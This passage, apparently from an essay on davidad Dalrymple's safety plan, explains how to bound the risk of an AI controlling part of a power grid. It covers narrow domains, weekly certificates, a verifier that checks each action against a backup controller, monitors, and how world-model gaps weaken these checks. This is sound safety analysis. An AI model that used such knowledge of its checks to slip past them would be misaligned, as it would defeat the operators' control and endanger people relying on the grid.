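Choosing a narrow domain is the most direct way to make the model more likely to be adequate. Under Dalrymple's criteria, an early application should involve a system that scientists already understand, that people can measure in enough detail, and whose behaviour doesn't depend too heavily on small differences in its starting state. The difficulty should come from the number of interacting parts. Part of a power grid fits these criteria fairly well, provided that the AI's commands have little effect outside it. In such a domain, the ranges in a credal set can be narrower without excluding reality, and a few years of records may cover most of what can happen.

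Time limits keep the planner's horizon short and reduce the number of steps over which errors can add up. davidad's 2022 plan includes them at every level, from decades for the AI's overall policy to very short periods for particular tasks. A certificate for the grid might last one week, but if operators simply renew it every week, the risks add up over the year. The limit helps if people use each week's observations to correct the model, or stop when the monitor finds something the model didn't allow.

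A fallback controller reduces the chance that an inadequate model leads to harm. Dalrymple describes one design, in which a fast verifier checks every action before the AI takes it:

1. The AI proposes an action.
2. The verifier tries to prove that, after this action, a simple backup controller would still be very likely to bring the system to a safe state.
3. If the proof succeeds, the AI takes the action.
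4. If the proof fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. The proof from the step before shows that it can still reach safety.

The backup only has to run the grid safely, not well, so the proof about it can be much simpler than a proof about the AI. However, the verifier still relies on the world model. If the modellers left out ventilators, the verifier may count a district without power as a safe state. A backup with its own track record is better protection. Another of Dalrymple's criteria is that the application already has a working controller. Operators who used that controller to run the grid for decades before the AI arrived have evidence of its safety that doesn't depend on the new model.

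Together these measures could bring the total within the limit. Suppose a narrower domain reduces the chance of an inadequate model to 0.2 per cent, monitoring and a fallback reduce the chance of harm in that case to 1 per cent, and the proof gives a bound of 0.5 in 10,000. The total is then about 0.7 in 10,000. Auditors would have to be right in 499 cases out of 500, which is demanding, but much less so than 1,999 out of 2,000.

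The fallback has to act before the harm is done. If the operators restore power only when a monitor reports a problem, patients on ventilators may already be dead. A fixed rule that no home may lose power for more than an hour doesn't depend on detecting a problem, so it would protect everyone whose battery lasts that long, including patients the modellers never thought of.
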